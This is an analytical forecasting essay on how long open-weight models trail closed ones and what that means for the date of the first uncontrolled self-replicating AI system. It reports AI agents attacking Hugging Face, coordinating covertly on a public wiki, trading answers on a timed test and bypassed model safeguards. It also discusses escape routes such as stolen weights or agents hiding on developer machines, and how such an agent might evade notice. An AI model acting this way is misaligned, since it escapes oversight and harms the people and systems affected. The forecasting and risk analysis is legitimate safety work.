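A forecast requires the lag at the time when a closed model first becomes capable of autonomous replication, which may be a year or more after the latest measurement. The six-month estimate is for late 2026. The lag depends on how quickly open-weight developers can reproduce what closed developers have done and on whether they then publish the weights. Both could change before a closed model becomes capable of replication.

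### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar text. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and the developer uses the grades as rewards in further training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three such campaigns. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. MiniMax held 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, skills a replicating agent would also need. When Anthropic released a new model during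 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Distillation can therefore begin almost as soon as a closed model goes on sale. It shortens the lag because the open-weight developer doesn't have to discover good solutions itself, but the developer still has to collect the closed model's answers and train on them.

People disagree about how much of the catch-up distillation explains. Anthropic argues that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with them and supports limits on chip exports to China, which look less effective if Chinese companies are catching up on their own. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation is not a crucial factor. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000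 exchanges were too few to matter much, but agrees that the 150 to 400 billion tokens Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected between them could noticeably improve a model. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, though, according to Lambert. In that training a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

The accusations have continued. In June 2026, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).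 *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for this. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, so even if Kratsios is right, it could have influenced only the last stage of Kimi K3's training. The accusations are better evidence that distillation happens than that it accounts for most of the catch-up. Measuring distillation's share would require knowing how good the same model would have been without it.

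Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold. The reduction is smaller for small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation may therefore shorten the open-weight lag more than it shortens the second lag, between the best open-weight model and one that is cheap to host.

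### The gap in computing power

Closed developers' largest advantage is computing power, which they use for training and for the many experiments that come before it. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch's dataset shows a similar ratio for individual models. It lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for training Kimi K2.5 and about eleven times as many for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵, a speculative figure).

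A simple model shows how such a ratio becomes a lag. Call a developer's computing power, multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power, its effective computing power. Suppose this grows by a factor G each year for everyone, and closed developers have R times as much as open-weight developers. Open-weight developers then reach today's closed level after L months, when their growth has made up the ratio:

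L = 12 × log(R) / log(G)

If G is 10, a value chosen only for illustration, a tenfold advantage (R = 10) gives a lag of 12 months. If distillation and copied methods cut the advantage to 2.5 times, the lag is 4.8 months. Under this formula, a large advantage in computing power need not produce a growing lag, because the lag stays constant as long as R does. Doubling R adds 3.6 months to the lag if G is 10, or about five months if G is 5.

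Epoch AI thinks the difference in capability has changed little so far because the overall ratio has changed little. But it gives several reasons the ratio might grow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold back their Chinese competitors. Closed developers can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. Even Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

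Chinese developers could reduce the ratio by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or eventually buying better ones made in China. Epoch AI thinks the American lead is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain about what happens after that. So if the closed crossing date is in 2027 or 2028, more Chinese computing power is a weak reason to assume a much shorter lag.

### Copied methods and new developers

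Open-weight developers can also save effort by copying methods. Once one company shows that something works, others know it is worth trying, and they can learn the details from publications or from researchers who change jobs. For example, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

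Copying also takes time, and Epoch AI supposes that a new training run lasts three months, during which closed developers move further ahead. Z.ai avoided part of this wait with GLM-5.3 by continuing to train the base model it already had. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), it had the model practise in a larger and more varied set of simulated work environments, and used AI agents to build some of them. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that American data companies are selling training environments to Chinese developers, possibly including ones that closed developers also use. If a closed model learns to replicate mainly through practice on long tasks, open-weight developers may be able to buy or build much of what they need to train a model that can do the same.

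New developers can start from existing open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose makers could lawfully learn from the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi, although the companies behind GPT and Claude prohibit this use of their models' outputs. A newcomer shortens the lag only if its model becomes the best open-weight one, and Amazon's Ergo was not the best when it came out in December 2026. Newcomers still make the lag less likely to grow if any one company stops publishing its models.

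### When closed developers delay their own releases

Lambert thinks the largest reason Chinese models stay close to the public frontier is that American companies take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Chinese developers keep improving their models during those months. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that such delays explain the faster catch-up.

Delaying a closed model's release can shorten the lag without making the open-weight model arrive any sooner. Suppose a closed model is ready in January and an open-weight model will match it in September, whatever the closed developer does. If the developer releases its model in April instead of February, the lag counted from release falls from seven months to five. A forecaster who added the five-month lag to the original February date would get July, two months too early.

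Suppose an open-weight developer needs five months of access to a closed model to match it by distillation. If the closed model is released in February, the open-weight match arrives in July. Delaying the release to April delays the match to September, though the lag is still five months. Closed developers' caution can therefore slow open-weight models only to the extent that open-weight developers depend on access to closed ones.

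Keeping the strongest models private has the same effect for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lambert thinks both companies very likely also have far better models in-house than Z.ai and Moonshot do. If a developer keeps the first closed model capable of replication in-house, others can't distil it and may not know it exists. The lag, counted from that model's completion, could then be much longer than any lag measured between released models.

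### The GLM-5.3 delay

Open-weight developers can also hold back their own models. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and that it gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai's announcement, which Lambert quotes, gives the same reason and promises the complete weights once the evaluations and other preparations are finished.

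eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai did publish the weights, and its model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. The card also says that the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended its training. Replication skills could likewise develop faster than a developer expects, and it would then have to decide whether to publish a model it had already finished.

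The two-week delay adds too little to the lag to matter in most forecasts. It also did not make the published model safe. Anthropic later found that users could easily bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards (Abdullahi 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). The delay matters more as a precedent, because a developer that has waited two weeks for safety tests may wait three months for a more dangerous model, which would add three months to the lag.

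### If nobody publishes the weights

Developers also withhold weights for commercial reasons, and they change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Alibaba has published the weights of many smaller models but kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Baidu switched to open weights with ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Mozilla reports that a major American developer had returned to open weights by September 2026.

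If no developer ever publishes the weights of a model capable of replication, the lag never ends. Such a model could then run on machines its developer doesn't control only if its weights were stolen or leaked. Including this case in an average lag would make the average infinite, so it needs its own probability. If a forecaster gives this case a 15% chance and otherwise expects a lag of around six months, the median lag is still close to six months, but there is a 15% chance that no such model is ever published.

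That probability depends on every developer, because one release is enough. Suppose six developers each train a capable model, and each independently has a 30% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Lambert likewise argues that if GLM-5.3 did not spread cyber skills, another model would.

But the decisions are not independent, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and one order from Beijing could stop them all. American developers would then determine the lag. At its release, Ergo was nearly four months further behind closed models than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been, so the lag would grow by about that much at first. It might grow further, since Western developers would lose the Chinese models they now learn from. Publication would end completely only if similar decisions were made in several countries, so a reasonable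 guess is a 10–20% chance that capable weights stay unpublished for years.

### Government policy in December 2026

The US government has not banned open weights. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, though Axios reported in August that the Trump administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such strong cyber skills would probably make attacks much worse. Supporters of open release point out that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after American closed models refused to help.

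The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. It did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if the administration extended it to open models, a Chinese company could decline to take part.

On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, in The Record, reports that the chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The ban wouldn't stop someone launching a replicating agent from downloading the weights. Building up American open models could shorten the lag if it produced a model better than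 the Chinese ones, or keep the lag from growing if Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs.

Chinese policy matters more to the lag, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while calling for human control over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cyber or biology. Z.ai chose its two-week delay itself. Current policy therefore does little to stop the release of a model capable of replication, but the government could reverse that policy faster than anyone could build new data centres.

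### Replication in developers' safety rules

Some companies have written rules for dangerous capabilities, but the two leading American ones have reduced the role of replication in theirs. Air and colleagues trace the change at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication as a reason to apply ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Since OpenAI's change, described earlier, replication ability alone no longer delays a release there either. Other abilities that a replicating agent would need, such as hacking, can still delay one.

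These rules also bind only the company that wrote them, so they don't apply to Moonshot or Z.ai. They do apply to OpenAI's own open-weight models, but they would not delay a successor to gpt-oss-120b for replication ability alone. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A developer may therefore release a model's weights even if the model passes a replication test.

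### Convergence or widening?

Two findings support the view that the lag will shrink. Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times halved with each era, and Mozilla found that the time horizons of open-weight models double faster than those of closed models. At the rates Mozilla measured, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and take the lead in August 2027. But they would have to do so with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, which is a good reason to doubt that the rates will last.

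The record since 2023 only partly supports this view. The lag in cyber skills fell between 2025 and 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag at release is among the shortest on record. But Kimi K2.6 took slightly longer to pass Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026 than DeepSeek-R1 took to reach several of o1-preview's scores a year earlier. On that comparison, open-weight developers had become no faster at catching up with a new kind of ability.

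The lag could widen because of the data centres now under construction and AI systems that speed up research. Public tests had not shown a wider lag by December 2026, eight months after Epoch AI set out the case for one. Much of the new computing power may not have affected released models yet, and public tests could miss a growing lead while closed developers keep their best models private. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes the pattern that best fits the record: every four to six months, a new open-weight model makes the gap look smaller than ever, and then closed models move ahead again.

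Six months is therefore still the best central estimate of the lag if closed models cross the threshold for autonomous replication in the next year or two. The lag can shrink by only a few more months before it reaches zero, but it could grow by much more if closed developers increase their advantage in computing power or if open-weight developers decide to withhold their weights.

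## How does the lag change the expected date?

A six-month lag delays the first uncontrolled system by six months only if that system runs on open weights. The delay is shorter if another route may produce one sooner. The lag is also small compared with the uncertainty about when closed models will become able to replicate.

### From the closed date to the open-weight date

For the open-weight route, the calculation is a sum:

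open-route date = closed crossing date + lag + release-to-event delay

The table shows the open-route date for three lags, assuming a closed crossing date of January 2027, counted from the closed model's public release. For each lag, it gives the date if somebody launches a working system as soon as the weights come out and the date if they launch three months later. The crossing date, lags and delay are all illustrative.

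| Lag | No further delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 7 months | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 12 months | January 2028 | April 2028 |

Lags of four and seven months both fall within the three-to-eight-month range that fits the evidence for late 2026. A twelve-month lag would require closed developers to pull further ahead.

Each extra month of lag or delay makes the open-route date one month later. Forecasters have many measurements of the lag but almost none of the delay, so they may be inclined to refine the lag and leave the delay at zero, as Ånestrand's offshoot of *AI 2027* nearly does.

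The sum gives a date only for replication by open-weight models. Autonomous replication could happen earlier by another route, such as stolen weights, agents that rent a closed model, or closed agents that escape control inside a developer.

### When another route may come first

Suppose that, from the closed crossing date onwards, the other routes together have a constant monthly chance h of producing an uncontrolled system. Suppose also that the open-weight route produces one after L months if nothing has happened by then, where L is the lag plus the release-to-event delay. The chance that nothing has happened after t months is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances over the whole period from zero to L gives the average wait:

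expected wait = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

The table uses illustrative values of 2% and 10% for h. It also gives the chance that the open-weight route comes first, which is e^(−hL).

| L | Expected wait, h = 2% | Open weights first | Expected wait, h = 10% | Open weights first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.8 months | 92% | 3.3 months | 67% |
| 7 months | 6.5 months | 87% | 5.0 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 10.7 months | 79% | 7.0 months | 30% |

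Raising the lag L from 4 to 12 months delays the open-weight route by eight months. It delays the expected first event by 6.8 months if h is 2%, and by 3.7 months if h is 10%. With the illustrative crossing in January 2027 and h at 10%, the expected date moves from April to August 2027. Without the other routes, it would move from May 2027 to January 2028.

The longer the lag, the less an extra month of it adds to the expected wait, because that month matters only if no other route has already produced an uncontrolled system. If other routes have a 10% chance of producing one each month and the lag is 12 months, there is about a 30% chance that none has done so by the end of the lag, so one more month of lag adds about 0.3 months to the expected wait. The same reasoning applies if the monthly chance varies over time.

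The other routes also cap the expected wait. If nobody ever published capable weights, it would be 1/h, which is 50 months at 2% and 10 months at 10%. At 10%, the expected date is only three months earlier with an L of one year than with an endless L.

Many forecasters quote a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. At 10% a month, the other routes have an even chance of producing the event within 6.9 months. Increasing L beyond that doesn't change the median, so lags of 7 and 12 months give the same date. At 2% a month, the median keeps getting later until L reaches about 35 months.

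There is hardly any evidence for choosing h. *The Next Ecology*, an essay about self-replicating AI, argues that a closed frontier model could not yet usefully copy itself out, because running it takes a GPU cluster that costs about a million dollars. That supports a low value of h for stolen or self-copied weights, but the argument doesn't apply to agents that rent a closed model or hide on their developer's own machines. Cotra estimates that agents could probably keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company by about February 2027, which supports a higher value.

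In practice, the lag probably matters even less than in the formula, for two reasons. A closed agent on its developer's computers does not have to earn money, so it might get out of control before any closed model is capable of full replication. A longer lag also makes closed weights more valuable to steal, so h would rise with L. But developers have tightened their monitoring since July 2026, which could lower h if it works.

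### What the lag does to the uncertainty

The standard deviation measures how widely a forecast is spread. For a bell-shaped forecast, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true date lies within one standard deviation of the centre. Suppose the closed crossing date has a standard deviation of 18 months and the lag has one of 3 months. Both figures are illustrative, but 3 months is reasonable for the lag, given that the lags in yaroslavvb's record run from 2.2 to 9.8 months. If the two are independent, their squares add:

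total standard deviation = √(18² + 3²) = √333 ≈ 18.2 months

The lag moves the centre of the forecast by its full length but hardly widens the spread. Even if the lag's standard deviation were 6 months, the forecast's total standard deviation would be only 19 months.

With a spread this wide, each extra month of lag lowers the chance that the event happens by a given date by about two percentage points, for dates near the centre of the forecast. Suppose, again for illustration, that the forecast for when a closed model crosses is centred on January 2028. A closed model then has about a 75% chance of crossing by January 2029. With no delay after release, the chance that the open-weight route has produced a system by the same date is 63% if the lag averages six months and 50% if it averages twelve.

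Once people know that a closed model has crossed the threshold, the 18 months of uncertainty about when that would happen disappears. All the remaining uncertainty comes from the lag and the release-to-event delay, so better measurements of the lag are much more useful after the closed crossing than before it.

New evidence about closed models can easily move a forecast by more than the whole lag. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering (SWE), reports that its author's probability of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 nearly doubled in early 2026, from around 15% to a little under 30%. The author had also expected AI systems to manage easy-to-check tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests, and now puts the factor at about 20. According to the post, time horizons doubled roughly every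 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, a fivefold error is equivalent to about eight months of progress.

#### Dependence between the date and the lag

The closed crossing date and the lag may not be independent. Redwood Research expects that if its milestones come early, the gaps between them will be short. An early crossing could likewise come with a shorter open-weight lag, because if all developers progress quickly, open-weight developers make up a given disadvantage in computing power sooner. But if closed developers progress quickly because their own unreleased models do much of the research, an early crossing would come with a longer lag.

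An illustrative correlation of 0.5 between the closed date and the lag raises the total standard deviation to 19.7 months, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 16.7, so most of the spread still comes from the closed date. The correlation matters more for the choice of lag. Someone who expects a closed model to cross the threshold in 2027 should use the lag that fits the kind of progress needed for that date, which may differ from their average lag across all scenarios.

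#### Medians and missing releases

Adding a median crossing date, a median lag and a median delay usually gives a date that is too early. Delays cannot be shorter than zero but can last for years, and when several follow one another, their long tails push the median of the total beyond the sum of the medians. For example, if two independent delays each have a median of six months and a constant chance of ending in any month, the median of their total is 14.5 months, not 12. Redwood Research's forecasts contain a large gap of this kind. The median dates of two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but the author's median for the time between them, if the earlier one arrives before 2035, is about 1.75 years.

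The chance that nobody publishes capable weights barely changes the median lag, but it has a larger effect on the median open-route date. With the same illustrative 15% chance as before and a total standard deviation of 18.2 months, that date moves about four months later, because the overall probability reaches 50% only once the event has happened in 59% of the cases where somebody does publish (0.5 / 0.85).

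### Starting the lag on the wrong day

Adding a lag measured from public release to an internal date can cause an error of months, as Anthropic's Mythos models show. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, and a small number of partners received the model on April 7. The public got its first Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 105 days after internal use began (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

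With a six-month lag from public release, an open-weight model would match Fable 5 in early December 2026. A forecaster who added the same six months to February 24 would expect the match in late August. To get the December date when counting from February 24, the forecaster needs a lag of nine and a half months.

Even the public release date is debatable for hacking skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers could therefore use most of Fable 5's abilities in June, but perhaps not the ones a replicating agent would need to break into computers.

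The correction may also grow. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) expect companies to have more reason to keep models private as the models become useful for AI research, because releasing them would give competitors the same help. The correction of three and a half months from the Mythos case may therefore be too short for a crossing in 2028.

### Looking back when the forecast looks forward

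Most measurements of the lag start from an open-weight model and count back to an earlier closed model that it matches, but a forecast requires an estimate of how long open-weight models will take to match a closed model that is ahead of them. *How far behind are open models*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The two are equal if the lag stays constant.

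Backward-looking and forward-looking measures of the lag can differ a great deal. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated both on Epoch's capabilities index when Kimi K3 came out in July. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure, but scaling01 expected Chinese models to need between 8.6 and 11 months to match Mythos Preview, depending on which trend they followed.

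According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview's gains were above the company's previous trend. If a closed model jumps several months ahead of its trend, open-weight developers improving at their usual pace need those extra months to match it. The first closed model capable of replication may well be one that jumped ahead, because a larger jump is more likely to cross any given threshold. In that case, the six-month lag could be too short.

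Some closed models have scores that no open-weight model has yet reached, so those lags are still growing. If an analyst dates each lag by the closed model's release and leaves out the unfinished ones, recent lags look too short. *How far behind are open models* avoids this by dating each lag by the open-weight release that ended it. This makes the comparison with earlier periods fair, but it does not show how long the unfinished lags will last.

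### Using a general lag for a particular skill

The lag has to be measured on the same ability as the date when closed models cross the threshold. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 six months behind closed models overall but four months behind in cyber skills, so a forecaster who used the overall lag for cyber skills would predict a date two months too late. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

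Replication needs several skills, so it is safer to date each one separately. An open-weight model crosses the threshold when it has the last of them:

open crossing date = latest of (closed date for each skill + lag for that skill)

Suppose closed models become good enough at hacking in April 2026 and at earning money in January 2027, and open-weight models lag by eight months in hacking and five in earning money. Open-weight models then acquire the two skills in December 2026 and June 2027, so they have both five months after closed models do. The longer lag in hacking doesn't affect that date, because closed models became good enough at hacking nine months before they did at earning money.

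If closed models had not become good enough at hacking until December 2026, open-weight models would have followed in August 2027, and the lag for replication would have been seven months. So the skill with the longest lag determines the date only if closed models acquired it fairly late.

### Counting the same months twice

Adding the open-weight lag to a hosting wait that already includes it can cause a large error. The earlier rough estimates were six months for the lag and nine more for a model that fits on one GPU, a total of fifteen months. Counting the lag twice would raise that to twenty-one.

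Forecasters can make the same mistake when they account for improving defences. If defenders keep raising the skill an agent needs, the formula L / (1 − f) gives the total wait between closed models crossing the threshold and open-weight models crossing it. This total already includes the lag, so forecasters should use it in place of the lag rather than add the two.

Using the announcement date can cause a smaller error, because the weights may come out later, as GLM-5.3's did. Epoch's data list July 16 as Kimi K3's release date, but AISI reports that Moonshot had announced the weights for the end of July. If the lag runs to the day the weights come out, the release-to-event delay must start on that day too. Starting it at the announcement would count the time between the two dates twice.

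### Extrapolating the two trends separately

A forecaster could also fit separate trends to closed and open-weight models, then estimate the date each trend crosses the threshold. Open-weight models can then overtake closed ones in the forecast simply because their fitted line is steeper.

Mozilla's figures have this effect. The closed lead of 1.74 times is 0.80 doublings. With doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 for closed ones, open-weight models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or 0.075, doublings a month, so they draw level after:

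0.80 / 0.075 ≈ 11 months

After that, the trends imply a negative lag, meaning that open-weight models would be ahead of closed ones. Suppose that replication requires a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that closed models start from the 12 hours Mozilla gives for Claude Opus 4.6. Closed models would then reach 167 hours after 21 months and open-weight models after 18. If the lag instead stayed at Mozilla's 4.4 months, open-weight models would get there after 25 months. The two methods start from the same data, but their results differ by more than seven months.

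The catch-up date is also very sensitive to the doubling times. If the true doubling time for open-weight models were 4.5 months instead of 3.9, they would need 20 months to catch up. With a doubling time of 5 months, they would need 44 months. These alternatives are illustrative, but errors of that size are plausible when only a few open-weight models have measured time horizons.

In other data, the lag is not clearly shrinking. *How far behind are open models* found that it had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks. In Doubleword's June 2026 exercise, the lag on one index reached zero on December 3. When Doubleword repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other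 benchmarks.

scaling01 got conflicting results for the same group of models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trends had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On Epoch's index, they never caught up. A forecast that depends on the trends crossing therefore depends heavily on the choice of index.

Separate trends for open-weight and closed models also leave out the fact that open-weight developers learn from closed models' outputs and methods. These developers would lose much of that help once they took the lead. A steeper open-weight trend is still some evidence that the lag will shrink, so a forecaster can shorten the lag gradually and assign a small separate probability to open-weight models taking the lead.

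### When to forecast open-weight models directly

Sometimes it is better to leave out the closed crossing date and the lag, and estimate the open-weight crossing date directly. The formula then becomes:

open-route date = open-weight crossing date + release-to-event delay

This method avoids the errors that come from choosing a lag. It is most useful when only the company knows when its closed model crosses the threshold, or when open-weight models are already close to the threshold and have several results on the relevant tests.

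scaling01's forecast for Mythos Preview's score is an example. The trend for all leading Chinese models reached that score on March 7, 2027, with a 90% interval from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend reached it on December 23, 2026, and Z.ai's on December 31. The choice of trend therefore moved the date by more than two months, and even the 90% intervals assumed that the fitted trend was the right one. Real models also arrive in steps, so the crossing comes on a release day, not when a smooth line reaches the score.

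The forecast used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch later put at 157.3. Starting from the higher score would have brought the dates forward. On a different measure, the Progress Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 by early November 2026. Fable 5 is within about a point of Mythos Preview, by scaling01's figures.

The main problem with forecasting replication directly is the lack of data. METR's time horizons would be a natural measure, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public frontier models, and METR may take some time to add a new one and skips some. In spring 2026, a reader of *How far behind are open models* pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had measured was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025, with a time horizon of 58 minutes. General scores also arrive late. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no ECI score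 in the data Epoch AI published in May, a month after the model's release.

The hack-and-copy test by Air and colleagues is closer to autonomous replication, but it covers only four open-weight models released within a few months of one another, too few to show a trend. Researchers would have to repeat the test on new open-weight models, with the same targets and harness, before extrapolating the results.

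Forecasting from the lag assumes that open-weight developers will follow closed ones at a predictable distance, including in a skill they have not yet shown. A direct forecast assumes that open-weight models will keep improving at their recent pace whatever closed developers do. If closed developers paused or stopped others from distilling their models, a trend fitted to past open-weight scores would probably give too early a date. Both approaches must also allow for developers who decide not to publish.

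For a forecast several years ahead, using the lag is better than extending the open-weight trend, because closed models have a longer and more complete record. It is also better for a new ability on which open-weight models still score close to zero, since they have no trend to extend. For the next few months, the lag is useful mainly for ruling out replication by open-weight models. If careful tests show that no released closed model can replicate, and the lag is about six months, an open-weight model probably won't be able to within the next few months either. That inference fails if the testers used a poor harness or if open-weight developers reach the ability first.

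The lag no longer affects the expected date if an open-weight model is already capable enough for autonomous replication. *The Next Ecology* argues that Kimi K3 may be that model. If so, both crossing dates are in the past, and a forecast for the open-weight route has to estimate only how much of the release-to-event delay remains. Adding six months for the lag would make the expected date six months too late, because people have already downloaded the model.

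## How have forecasts that used the lag fared?

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, written in 2025, gives a date for every step from the first capable closed model to a large population of uncontrolled agents. Its dates for 2026 have passed. Open-weight models reached roughly the expected ability on time, but by December 5, 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed any uncontrolled self-running system.

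### What the timeline predicted

In the scenario, the first capable model appears in early 2026, and the first wave follows about six months later, after an open release. Some people deploy the open model carelessly, and others send agents out on purpose. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million by the spring of 2027.

Ånestrand wrote in a reply to a reader that uncontrolled agents will probably trail the frontier by a few months, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that much. On this view, the lag delays the first of these agents and also limits how capable they are at any time.

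Later in the scenario, in early 2027, the US government uses a much stronger closed model, called Agent-2, for cyberattacks. Some copies rent servers from cloud companies, and somebody at one of those companies extracts the weights and sells access. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the existing agents. Ånestrand therefore expects open weights to start the wave and leaked closed weights to strengthen it.

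The implied growth is fast at first and then slows. If the wave began with 100 copies in July, the population would have to double ten times in four months, or once every 12 days, to reach 100,000 in November. From November to April, it would double only about every 45 days.

### Has an uncontrolled system appeared?

Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a question on a play-money prediction market, uses precise criteria taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. An AI system must copy itself onto at least 50 devices, at least ten of which must belong to a different owner from the rest. The release can be accidental or deliberate. The system may send data back to its creator, but it must not need a human signal to keep spreading, and at least one of its copies must have made further copies.

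The market's criteria do not quite describe an uncontrolled self-running system. A worm that infected 60 computers could meet them even if people stopped it the next day. An agent that quietly paid for three rented servers for a year would not meet them, though it could still be uncontrolled.

The known cases from 2026 fall short of both standards. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues there that these agents communicated because their training rewarded it, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier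 Risk Council, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue. Neither incident produced an agent known to support itself outside OpenAI's computers.

Laboratory demonstrations came closer to replication, but the AI was less independent. Air and colleagues ran their chain of copies only on machines they had rented, and stopped it themselves. In June, researchers presented an AI worm that learns as it spreads. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes it as a prototype meant to help people prepare for such malware.

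Other agents have tried to cover their own costs. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a research deployment in which six agents work under limited budgets. One of them earned a first income by selling a book made from its essays. This was a step towards covering its costs, but one sale is far from a steady income, and the agents were part of an experiment set up by researchers. In July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord received an email sent in the name of an agent on a platform called iLands. That agent had earned nothing after 12 days, three articles and 22 likes.

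### How one could go unnoticed

Agents can do a lot before outsiders notice, as an abandoned German wiki showed. Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used it to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Those agents had left public messages, and an agent that did small paid jobs through ordinary accounts would leave much less to find.

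Finding suspicious activity would not settle whether an AI or a person was behind it. A participant in a discussion of a similar market on Manifold argued that it is practically impossible to tell a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that an AI owns from one that a person runs with AI tools. Investigators could trace payments and commands, but it is harder to prove that no person was involved than to prove that someone was. The agents in *OpenLife* faced the same problem when they sought a way to tell a truly autonomous agent from a person prompting a model by hand.

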